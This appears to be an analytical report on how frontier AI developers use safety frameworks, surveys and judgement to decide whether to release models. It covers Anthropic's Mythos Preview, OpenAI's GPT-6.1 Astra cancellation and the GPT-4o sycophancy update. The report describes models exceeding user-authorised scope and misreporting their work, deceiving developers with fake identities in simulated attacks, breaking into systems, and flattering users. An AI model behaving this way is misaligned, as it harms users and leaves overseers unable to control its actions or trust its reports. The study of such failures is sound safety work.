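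Anthropic had also set cutoffs for this survey. The result would count as evidence that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. No participant thought the model could completely automate the job, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The median estimate was a twofold boost.

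In February 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests. With an experimental setup, the model made one piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold gain. The company surveyed 16 employees, this time including fewer heavy users, and asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher if its tooling were improved for three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible.

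Staff then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". According to Anthropic, each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but said it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". On its policy page, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling the threshold out now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

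According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The most sceptical answer the survey offered was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have counted as a no. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

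METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by months of public use without credible reports of such automation. The public use could not have informed the decision to release the model. METR also objected that a model might speed up research dramatically without replacing anyone, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

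Even the original answers would have met the standard Anthropic set for Opus 4.5. Five of 16 is 31%, under half, and the median productivity gain was again 100%. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but the comparison suggests that the follow-up made the result look clearer without changing the decision. Anthropic set no threshold in advance for the second survey.

### What "none of sixteen" can establish

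If Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random from a large staff, and each had answered independently, the chance of finding nobody who believed the model met the threshold would be (1 − *p*)^16, where *p* is the share of the staff who believed it. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For a sample of *n* people, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. That gives 19% for 16 people (17% if calculated exactly), or 20% without the person who never answered. The survey is therefore compatible with almost a fifth of the staff believing that the model could do the job.

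Even this is generous, because colleagues don't form their opinions independently. They use the same tools, read the same internal messages and hear about the same failures. Sixteen people whose answers had a correlation of, say, 0.2 would provide about as much information as four independent people, since 16/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4. The exact upper limit would then be about 53%.

Anthropic's staff also share an interest in the company's success, and surveying 500 of them would not remove any resulting bias. The limit applies only to the share of staff who hold an opinion. All the staff could agree and still be wrong about what the model could do with better tools, particularly if they had not used it for long.

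### Mythos Preview and the new threshold

Version 3.0 of the policy dropped AI R&D-4 in February 2026, so Anthropic no longer had to decide whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, a judgement that had become difficult. The new threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace the company's entire research staff or if the pace of AI progress doubles. Another new threshold covers models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work. Anthropic believes several of its earlier models would have met this threshold, and it accepted that the threshold applied to its newest models and published its assessment of the risk.

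Version 3.0 described the doubling as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, specifies that the doubling refers to progress in overall AI capabilities.

Five days later, Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview, in which technical staff estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive. If the threshold had meant doubled productivity, the model would have crossed it. The old wording referred to progress, and nothing published shows that Anthropic changed it to avoid this result. But the company had been using the model internally since 24 February, so it had experience with the model when it settled the definition.

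Anthropic no longer used the automated research tasks as evidence, because Mythos Preview beat the best human scores on all of them. It turned instead to an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Staff fitted one straight line to the scores of earlier models over time and another to those of recent models, then divided the recent slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where they split the data. Anthropic had intended to use this ratio to rule out acceleration caused by AI, since AI could not have accelerated progress if progress had not accelerated at all. Progress had accelerated, so Anthropic had to work out the cause.

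Anthropic interviewed the researchers responsible for the gains, who attributed them to human work done without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but the evidence it could least substantiate in public. It added that Mythos Preview could not have caused an acceleration that happened while people were building it.

The company also argued that progress speeds up by much less than productivity does, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would require staff to be roughly 40 times as productive as without AI, about ten times the gain they reported. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent is then about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by about 30%. With an exponent of 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. The conclusion depends heavily on this exponent,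 which Anthropic estimated but did not publish.

In another survey, one of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up would lower these numbers, as had happened before, but did not do one. By the method above, one yes out of 18 is consistent with up to about 24% of staff agreeing.

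Anthropic decided that the model fell short mainly because of its experience of using the model every day. After talking with employees and observing their work, the Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company gave examples of the model's failures, such as running about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. But it wrote that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others, and that it was less confident than for any earlier model.

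The officer's judgement resembles what Schön called knowing-in-action, although that comparison is an inference. For example, an experienced manager can often tell that someone isn't ready for a job without being able to name a test the person would fail.

Some later cases left Anthropic less to decide because it could compare the new model with an earlier one. In May it found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. In July it judged that Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and also fell short of the threshold. Conclusions reached this way are only as reliable as the judgement about the earlier model.

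### Precaution at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has dealt with the same uncertainty by treating models as High before establishing that they were. In July 2025 it did this in biology for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It had no definitive proof that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, which is one way to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework did not require this caution, so the company's leadership could choose differently next time.

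Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets "alert thresholds" below them. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. A test score can require staff to investigate further, but they still have to judge whether the model has reached the critical level.

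Precaution seems most common where the company can manage the consequences. Anthropic had spent months preparing ASL-3 when it applied the standard to Opus 4. For Opus 4.6, it did not officially treat the AI R&D-4 threshold as crossed, but it wrote the risk report that crossing it would have required and published it days after the launch. None of these companies has used precaution to justify an open-ended halt to development. The models may really have been further from the thresholds with the most burdensome consequences, but the pattern also fits Karnofsky's observation that the threat of a pause put pressure on staff to judge that models fell short.

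### How many cases were clear

Capability thresholds can decide the clear cases and leave the marginal ones to people. If developers use judgement for a few difficult models, that is not evidence against thresholds guiding their decisions, unless most of the important cases are difficult.

| Model and threshold | Test evidence | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, known weapons | Mixed | Precaution |
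| Claude Opus 4.5, automated research | Just above the rule-out line | Staff survey and judgement |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | Mostly saturated | Staff survey and judgement, with a precautionary report |
| Mythos Preview, automated research | Saturated, with signs of acceleration | The officer's judgement |
| Mythos Preview, novel weapons | Below the main expert benchmark | Evidence, after the company interpreted the threshold |
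| Claude Opus 4.8, automated research | Weaker than an earlier model | Comparison |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Not definitive | Precaution |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Not definitive | Precaution |

Only Opus 4.8 was a straightforward case, though Mythos Preview's result on novel weapons was clear once Anthropic had decided what the threshold meant. The table makes these decisions look harder than they usually are, because companies write most about their hardest ones. Many smaller models fall so far below every threshold that nobody discusses them. Clear cases of a model crossing a threshold are much rarer. The best candidate is the model that OpenAI announced in September 2026 as the first to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

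Thresholds settle many cases, but mostly for models that few people were worried about. With the most capable models, which are the reason the frameworks exist, the tests have usually not settled the question, so people have had to decide. They did not necessarily decide badly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), criticised how Anthropic had tested that model, but expected that he would have supported its release if the testing had been adequate. He argued that thresholds exist for a reason, and that a company should ask whether passing every test for an ability would show that a model has it.

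When tests are inconclusive, the outcome can depend on how the rule treats doubt. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy treated doubt about whether a threshold had been crossed as a crossing, which is how Opus 4 got stronger safeguards. Under version 3.1, the automated-research threshold is met "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds. The company must still explain its reasoning and assess the overall risk, but an inconclusive result no longer counts as a crossing.

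## What stopped or limited actual releases

A developer that withholds a finished model gives up revenue, so it probably takes its reason seriously. If gates steer release decisions, that reason should usually be a threshold or safeguard standard in the developer's framework. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 roughly fits this expectation. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview does not, and OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra probably doesn't either.

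### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without a general commercial release.

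The main reason Anthropic gave was that the model could, on its own, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Companies can use this ability to repair their software, but criminals can also use it to break in before developers write a fix and users install it. Anthropic therefore decided to let defenders use the model first.

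In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." The rest of the card is consistent with this. Its chapter on the policy covers chemical and biological weapons and autonomy, while the cybersecurity tests have a separate chapter. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low under the policy. It believed, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even after a general release. Someone who knew only the policy and these results would have expected Anthropic to release the model.

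Critics took the footnote as evidence that the policy can no longer stop a release. Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changes the analysis if it releases one significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. Anthropic can meet that requirement and still release the model. Critics also thought "restricted" was too generous a description of a launch that reached around fifty organisations through three large cloud providers, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

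Defenders replied that Anthropic had assessed the model under its policy, found the risks low, and then dealt with a specific danger the policy didn't cover. They also pointed out that security specialists looking for flaws have to ask questions that a classifier for ordinary users would block.

The two sides mostly disagree about what a framework is for. If it is a minimum standard, a company can exceed it without contradicting it, so the defenders are right that Anthropic did nothing inconsistent. Still, the policy doesn't describe this decision, as the critics point out. In its overview of the release process, Anthropic reports what testers found and what it then decided, but it doesn't give a score that would have changed the decision or name the person who made it.

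The decision also fits the prediction that developers reframe the problem when they see what a model can do. Under its policy, Anthropic assesses whether a model creates certain kinds of catastrophic risk, but it based this decision on whether attackers would benefit from broad access before defenders had repaired their systems. The comparison with designers is an inference, and Mythos Preview is an imperfect example of a changed plan, because Anthropic didn't say that it had intended a general release. A partner programme can also bring in money and publicity.

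### The "Impressions" chapter

The Mythos Preview system card has a new chapter of about twenty pages called "Impressions". Anthropic explains that people who regularly use several language models know each has its own character, and that formal evaluations often miss the subtler parts of that character. The chapter includes staff assessments of how the model behaves in conversation and in software engineering, the model's views on the document describing how Anthropic wants it to behave, and what happens when it talks to itself or a user repeatedly types "hi".

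Staff chose the excerpts because they were striking, revealing, amusing or otherwise interesting, so they aren't a representative sample. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from the chapter because it had come from Claude Opus 4.6. The mistake was minor, but readers could not have detected it from the quotation, and nobody can check an anecdote by rerunning it.

Schön and Cross would expect people who work with a model to learn things they can't easily express as test results. Anthropic evidently agrees, since it now publishes some of what its staff noticed. This doesn't show that the staff's impressions affected the release, because Anthropic attributes the decision to what the model did in cybersecurity tests.

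### A similar danger, with a gate

OpenAI faced a similar problem four months later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already had a threshold for this danger, so OpenAI could not deploy the model without adequate safeguards.

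The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber capability. A limited set of organisations got the model first, in early September, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. OpenAI planned tighter limits on the most advanced cybersecurity work, which it would open first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

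In this case, OpenAI had written the criterion beforehand, the framework specified who would decide, and a delay and new safeguards followed. This is good evidence that a gate can limit a release, but weaker evidence that the gate determined the details, since people still had to decide which organisations would get access first, how long the others would wait, and which abilities to restrict.

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to similar abilities in their models by giving defenders earlier or fuller access. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's policy did not require any limit on that ground. Staff at the two companies may have reasoned in much the same way. If so, the decision can be traced to a framework at OpenAI but not at Anthropic because the companies had listed different dangers. The threshold still matters to outsiders, because OpenAI would have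 broken a published rule if it had released Astra without adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview without breaking one.

Governments can also limit a release. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, opening access customer by customer, because of security concerns. Someone who saw only a staggered launch might have attributed it to OpenAI's framework rather than to the government's request.

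### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), which summarises what Jain told the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper did not name the evaluations, but Jain said the model didn't reliably stay within the scope that users had authorised and didn't always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model would go beyond a request without asking for further directions.

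The two weaknesses are worse together. Suppose a programmer asks the model to repair one faulty function, and the model also changes a security setting that was in its way but reports only the repair. The programmer could have reversed the change if the model had reported it, and the incomplete report would have done little harm if the model had stayed within the request.

Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Jain also said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up at the first obstacle, but sometimes the obstacle is a permission the agent doesn't have. Persistence can therefore make a model both more useful and less safe. Balancing the two sounds more like making a judgement than checking a score against a threshold.

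If the bar was only the previous model's performance, a poor model would lower the standard for the next one. A successor could then have matched GPT-6 Astra and still behaved badly. The evidence about GPT-6 Astra was mixed. OpenAI had found it less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers.

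The cancellation had a commercial cost. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that losing a launch just before the developer conference would hurt. Jackson expects people to suspect a publicity stunt, but points to signs that investors were reacting badly to news about safety problems, which makes a stunt less plausible.

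OpenAI was under other pressures, however. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database. Anthropic's leaders had called for slower development earlier in September, and OpenAI's chief executive had backed the idea. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day. The test results alone may have been enough to stop the model, but OpenAI might have accepted the same results if it had not been under these pressures.

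Press reports variously described the model as delayed, scrapped and cancelled. OpenAI dropped that version but planned to keep using its base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). OpenAI may have fixed the problems by then, or it may have relaxed its standard. Results for both models on the same two evaluations would help show which, unless OpenAI trained the new model specifically to pass them.

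### Whether the bar was part of the Preparedness Framework

The standard that GPT-6.1 missed was most likely separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), the framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. It sets none for deceiving users or exceeding a task's scope. OpenAI listed some related dangers, such as a model deliberately underperforming on tests or undermining safeguards, as research areas because they didn't yet meet its criteria for a threshold.

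Tests for capability thresholds measure what a model can do for anyone who uses it, including an attacker, whereas Jain described what the model tended to do when a user gave it an ordinary task. So a model can lie about its work even if it is well below every capability threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows this division. Its alignment chapter includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, for instance about its coding work or when a search tool is broken. These tests cover problems similar to the two weaknesses Jain described. The Preparedness evaluations are in a separate chapter.

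In August, OpenAI had announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1, it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI published an account of the broader approach, *Managing frontier AI risk*, about seven weeks after the decision. This account covers misalignment after release as well as during internal use.

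The Preparedness Framework also covers safeguards, however. GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI would probably have needed strong safeguards for its successor too. An appendix lists a model's reliable obedience to instructions as a possible safeguard against misaligned behaviour. The Safety Advisory Group could therefore have treated the poor alignment results as a gap in the safeguards for a dangerous model. Jain's reported explanation isn't put in these terms, but it doesn't rule this out.

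OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is partly meant to meet European rules that require developers to assess risks including loss of control over a model, so alignment results could matter under this framework even without a Preparedness threshold. An outsider could not learn from either framework which of the two evaluations, or what size of decline, was enough to stop GPT-6.1.

OpenAI's later *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or systems try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses the limits of each method, including that models may recognise when someone is testing them. These details can help outsiders understand a poor result, but they also need to know how poor a result must be to prevent a release.

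### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had rejected subjective warnings in an earlier case, and later regretted it. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about how the company decided to release the update.

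OpenAI had trained the update with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change to the training had looked beneficial on its own.

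Before a launch, staff ran automated tests, checked for safety problems and offered the new version to a small share of users to compare it with the old one. Internal experts also spent time talking to the model, in what staff called "vibe checks". The automated tests of the April update generally looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

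OpenAI's experts had not specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but its launch process had no test for it. It therefore had to decide whether a vague feeling among some of its experts was reason enough to hold back an update with good numbers. It launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

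The Preparedness Framework was of little use here. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had published version 2, which removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI would instead handle it partly through its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Sycophancy differs from persuasion, but it was closer to that category than to any of the three that remained.

This case counts against the idea that qualitative impressions generally outweigh test results when developers make decisions, because OpenAI followed the test results over its testers' impressions. It supports Schön's separate claim that skilled people can notice a problem before they can describe it. But one success isn't enough to judge how reliable such impressions are. If the same testers had also thought that most earlier updates felt off, and those updates had caused no trouble, OpenAI would have had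 good reason to discount the testers' impressions.

OpenAI responded by changing its launch rules. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only indirectly or had only qualitative evidence. It also promised that someone would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

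More than a year before it cancelled GPT-6.1, OpenAI had said publicly that deception could block a launch. The criterion, or at least its subject, was therefore already in a blog post about the company's launch process, though not in the Preparedness Framework. On this evidence, the cancellation was less improvised than the framework alone would suggest. It also shows how a company can make a rule after a mistake and apply it to a later product. Design theorists describe this kind of learning, although ordinary bureaucracies do it too.

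### The GPT-4o launch of May 2024

The schedule appears to have driven the original launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. It had adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework five months earlier, and staff had to run the new tests before the launch.

Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in the *Washington Post* that July that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests, which they completed in about a week. One person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said there had been enough time to complete the tests but agreed that the schedule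 was tight.

In September 2024 Seetharaman reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that safety staff had nine days, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. According to people familiar with the project, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In the model's system card, published in August, OpenAI had rated it just above the threshold for medium risk in that category.

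Under the first framework OpenAI could release a model with a medium score, so it may have complied with every threshold, and a slower assessment would probably have led to the same decision. The reports are still damaging, because safety tests matter only if a bad result could change the decision. If the leaders had fixed the date and staff had no time to follow up on a surprising score, the tests could have prevented the launch only by revealing something obvious. These accounts come mostly from anonymous staff, who may have been the unhappiest, but an OpenAI employee confirmed the time pressure.

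Eight days after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published a statement for an international AI summit in Seoul that listed testing before release as the first of ten safety practices it actively used. Even by its critics' account, OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before release. But the statement did not include how much time the testers had been given or whether the launch date could have moved.

In June 2024 OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's new voice mode by a month, saying that it needed the time to "reach our bar to launch". One example it gave was the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content. OpenAI could evidently delay a feature for such reasons, even at a time when staff complained about the rush to release the model itself.

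### Whether frameworks made unscripted decisions possible

A supporter of frameworks could argue that they matter more than these cases suggest. Before a company can make an unplanned decision to withhold a model, somebody has to test it, understand the results and have enough standing to object. Executives also have to expect objections at some point before the launch. A framework can provide all of these conditions, even if none of its thresholds covers the danger the testers find.

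The Mythos Preview case gives this argument some support. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which had compiled the results for the ASL-3 decision in 2025, also ran cybersecurity tests on Mythos Preview. Anthropic had experienced staff and established ways of reporting to executives when the model did something the policy hadn't planned for. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns about GPT-6.1, which suggests something similar at OpenAI. This is close to Suchman's idea of a plan as a resource.

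But OpenAI and Anthropic might have employed many of these people anyway. A company that sells coding agents has commercial reasons to find out whether the agents lie about their work, and one whose software could be attacked has reasons to study cyberattacks. The "vibe checks" on GPT-4o were part of the ordinary launch process and produced a more useful warning than any formal test. The largest developers also tend to have frameworks, large testing teams and the most dangerous models, so we can't learn much by comparing them with smaller companies that have none of the three.

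The two GPT-4o cases also show that tests and staff are not enough. In 2024 OpenAI had a framework and a team to carry it out, but gave the team very little time. In 2025 its experts raised a doubt in time, but no rule required executives to give it much weight. By September 2026 OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it had recently dealt with several serious incidents. Either the promise or the incidents could explain why it acted on the alignment results for GPT-6.1.

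The supporter's explanation is therefore plausible for Mythos Preview and possible for GPT-6.1, but it implies that the framework's thresholds matter less than its effects on the organisation. A regulator who accepted this explanation would want to know whether testers had enough time, whether executives heard their doubts, and whether anyone could still move the launch date, since a company could satisfy the regulator on every threshold and still do badly on all three.

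## Decisions made during training and internal use

Most of the choices that shape a model are made before it reaches most of the checkpoints in safety frameworks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o update became sycophantic because staff chose to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. They made that choice at least weeks before the company debated whether to launch the update, and the launch meeting could only accept or reject the result.

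### What staff decide while a model trains

A language model's weights start as billions of random numbers. In pretraining, software has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures how wrong the prediction is (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η*g*, where *g* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the learning rate. If the learning rate is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss jumps, and if it is too low, training takes more computing time than necessary.

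Before the run, staff choose the data mixture, the share of text that comes from websites, books, computer code and other sources. Intuition is a poor guide to this choice. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on Hugging Face's own training runs, reports that scientific papers, which seem like ideal material, can make a small model worse because their narrow academic style is so unlike ordinary text.

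During the run, software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If the loss jumps, staff can wait, return to a checkpoint and change something, or abandon the run. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining, and staff decide which tasks the model practises in it and what earns a reward.

Developers also choose which snapshot of the model to keep, and this affects the safety tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its expert biology trials on a snapshot earlier than the final one because such trials take a long time. It relied on automated tests to argue that the two snapshots had comparable abilities.

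### Meta's OPT-175B

Developers rarely publish a record of these decisions as they make them. Meta did so for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights built to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3, by releasing the 114-page logbook its engineers kept. Training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the model. Susan Zhang, who worked on the project, also described it in a talk, and Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, published unofficial notes.

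Five engineers had about 1,000 graphics processors for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days if nothing went wrong, which left about two months to work out the settings. They spent the first of those months on about ten false starts, often changing a setting and then changing it back. Some of these runs were useless because of a bug in the code that divided the model among the processors. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that draws on the logbook, adds that trials on a smaller model exposed serious problems with the data. The text contained stray escape characters, and the model had lowered its loss by learning to predict them.

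The engineers intended the eleventh run to be the real one and gave it the settings they thought most promising. It became unstable within a few hundred steps. They lowered the learning rate and the limit on the size of *g*. Applying such a limit is called clipping. With a limit of 1.0, for example, software divides a *g* of size 3 by three before using it. They also adopted a published equation that they hoped would make the arithmetic more stable, and replaced one of the model's mathematical functions.

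The run continued after these changes, but the engineers couldn't tell whether the model was learning. They were using 16-bit numbers, which can't represent very small values. Software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor to keep small adjustments to the model from being rounded to zero, but the factor itself sometimes fell to zero.

In mid-November the team gave up on run 11. They had no strong evidence that its settings would work, so for run 12 they copied the published settings for GPT-3 and similar models as closely as they could.

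Run 12 also became unstable. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that when the loss diverged, they returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. They learned to pick checkpoints where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals in the model's last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. Over the last series of restarts, they cut the maximum learning rate from 0.00009 to 0.00003, raising it once along the way.

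### Reflection-in-action or ordinary troubleshooting

The change from run 11 to run 12 resembles what Schön called reflection-in-action, although this comparison is an inference. The engineers' usual move, adjusting the settings, kept producing unwelcome surprises. They then changed the problem as well as the solution, looking for settings that would survive until the deadline instead of the best settings. According to Teague, they had no formal process for systematic experiments and made most decisions through Socratic debate. They also had little time to reflect, since idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, according to the logbook.

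A sceptic could call this ordinary troubleshooting, since technicians often go back to a configuration known to work after several repairs have failed. Other teams have adopted a fixed routine for jumps in the loss. When the loss jumped during the training of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, staff returned to a point before the jump, skipped some batches of data and continued.

Meta's engineers also followed a routine for hardware failures. They paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They did this at least 35 times in two months, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that more than 70 other restarts were automatic.

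The sceptic is right about the hardware failures, and probably about most of the later changes to the learning rate. But the engineers worked out their rule for choosing checkpoints from failures during the run, and only then used it routinely. A record of only the later restarts would therefore overstate how much they had followed rules.

Routines can also stop working. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, an open project's account of training a 32-billion-parameter model, describes how staff tried several standard remedies for unstable training with little effect. The loss then jumped and did not return to its earlier level, so they needed a different approach.

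### Messy runs and tidy papers

In their paper, Zhang and colleagues mention that they briefly replaced the training algorithm with a simpler one, found that progress soon stalled, and switched back. They leave out that their first attempt was worthless because a setting they thought they had changed had not taken effect. The omission is harmless, but it fits the prediction that a written account will be tidier than the work it describes. Readers can check this for OPT-175B because Meta also published the logbook.

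Hugging Face makes the same complaint about published research in general, where "every decision seems obvious in hindsight." Its playbook describes how the team trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The team restarted one run after a trillion tokens, about 9% of the total. Even this account is partly a reconstruction, since the team says it tried to present an organised story instead of listing everything it did.

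The playbook also has a strict rule, called derisking, that acts as a small gate before every change: "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." Hugging Face concedes that the parts of a model interact and that nobody has time to test every combination, so staff still have to judge which experiments are worth running. Promising results from small experiments also sometimes don't hold at full size.

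As in the OPT-175B and SmolLM3 projects, frontier developers adjust weights to reduce a loss, save checkpoints and have only a few chances at a very expensive run. But OPT-175B came before the first safety frameworks, and SmolLM3 is too small to approach a capability threshold, so neither project can show whether a framework influences training.

Frontier developers also do some of this work with tools that outsiders lack. OpenAI researchers have used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug training runs. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the OpenAI model of that name, quotes people who appear to be company staff saying that their best test of a model was how well it predicted OpenAI's unpublished code.

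### What the frameworks require before release

The three companies' frameworks don't specify which data staff should use or what they should reward. They affect training mainly through rules that apply once a model has become dangerous. OpenAI's framework restricts development itself when a model reaches the "Critical" level.

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, once a model reaches certain thresholds for automating AI research, the company reviews the case for the model's safety before "large-scale internal deployments" as well as before an external launch. Staff could still use such a model on a small scale without that review.

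Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a rule for pausing training, whereas version 3 relies mainly on risk reports. Anthropic says its risk assessments also inform decisions about whether and how to continue training. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a discussion of a significantly more capable model when it releases the model. Mythos Preview was in wide internal use from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April. For those six weeks, the model was working on the company's own systems and outsiders had no such assessment of it.

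### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic carried out a private check before internal use of the model began. Early results during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal infrastructure. Staff could use snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready, including as coding agents that could act with little supervision. This time, Anthropic did not let staff use the first usable version as such an agent for 24 hours, and gave only a small group access.

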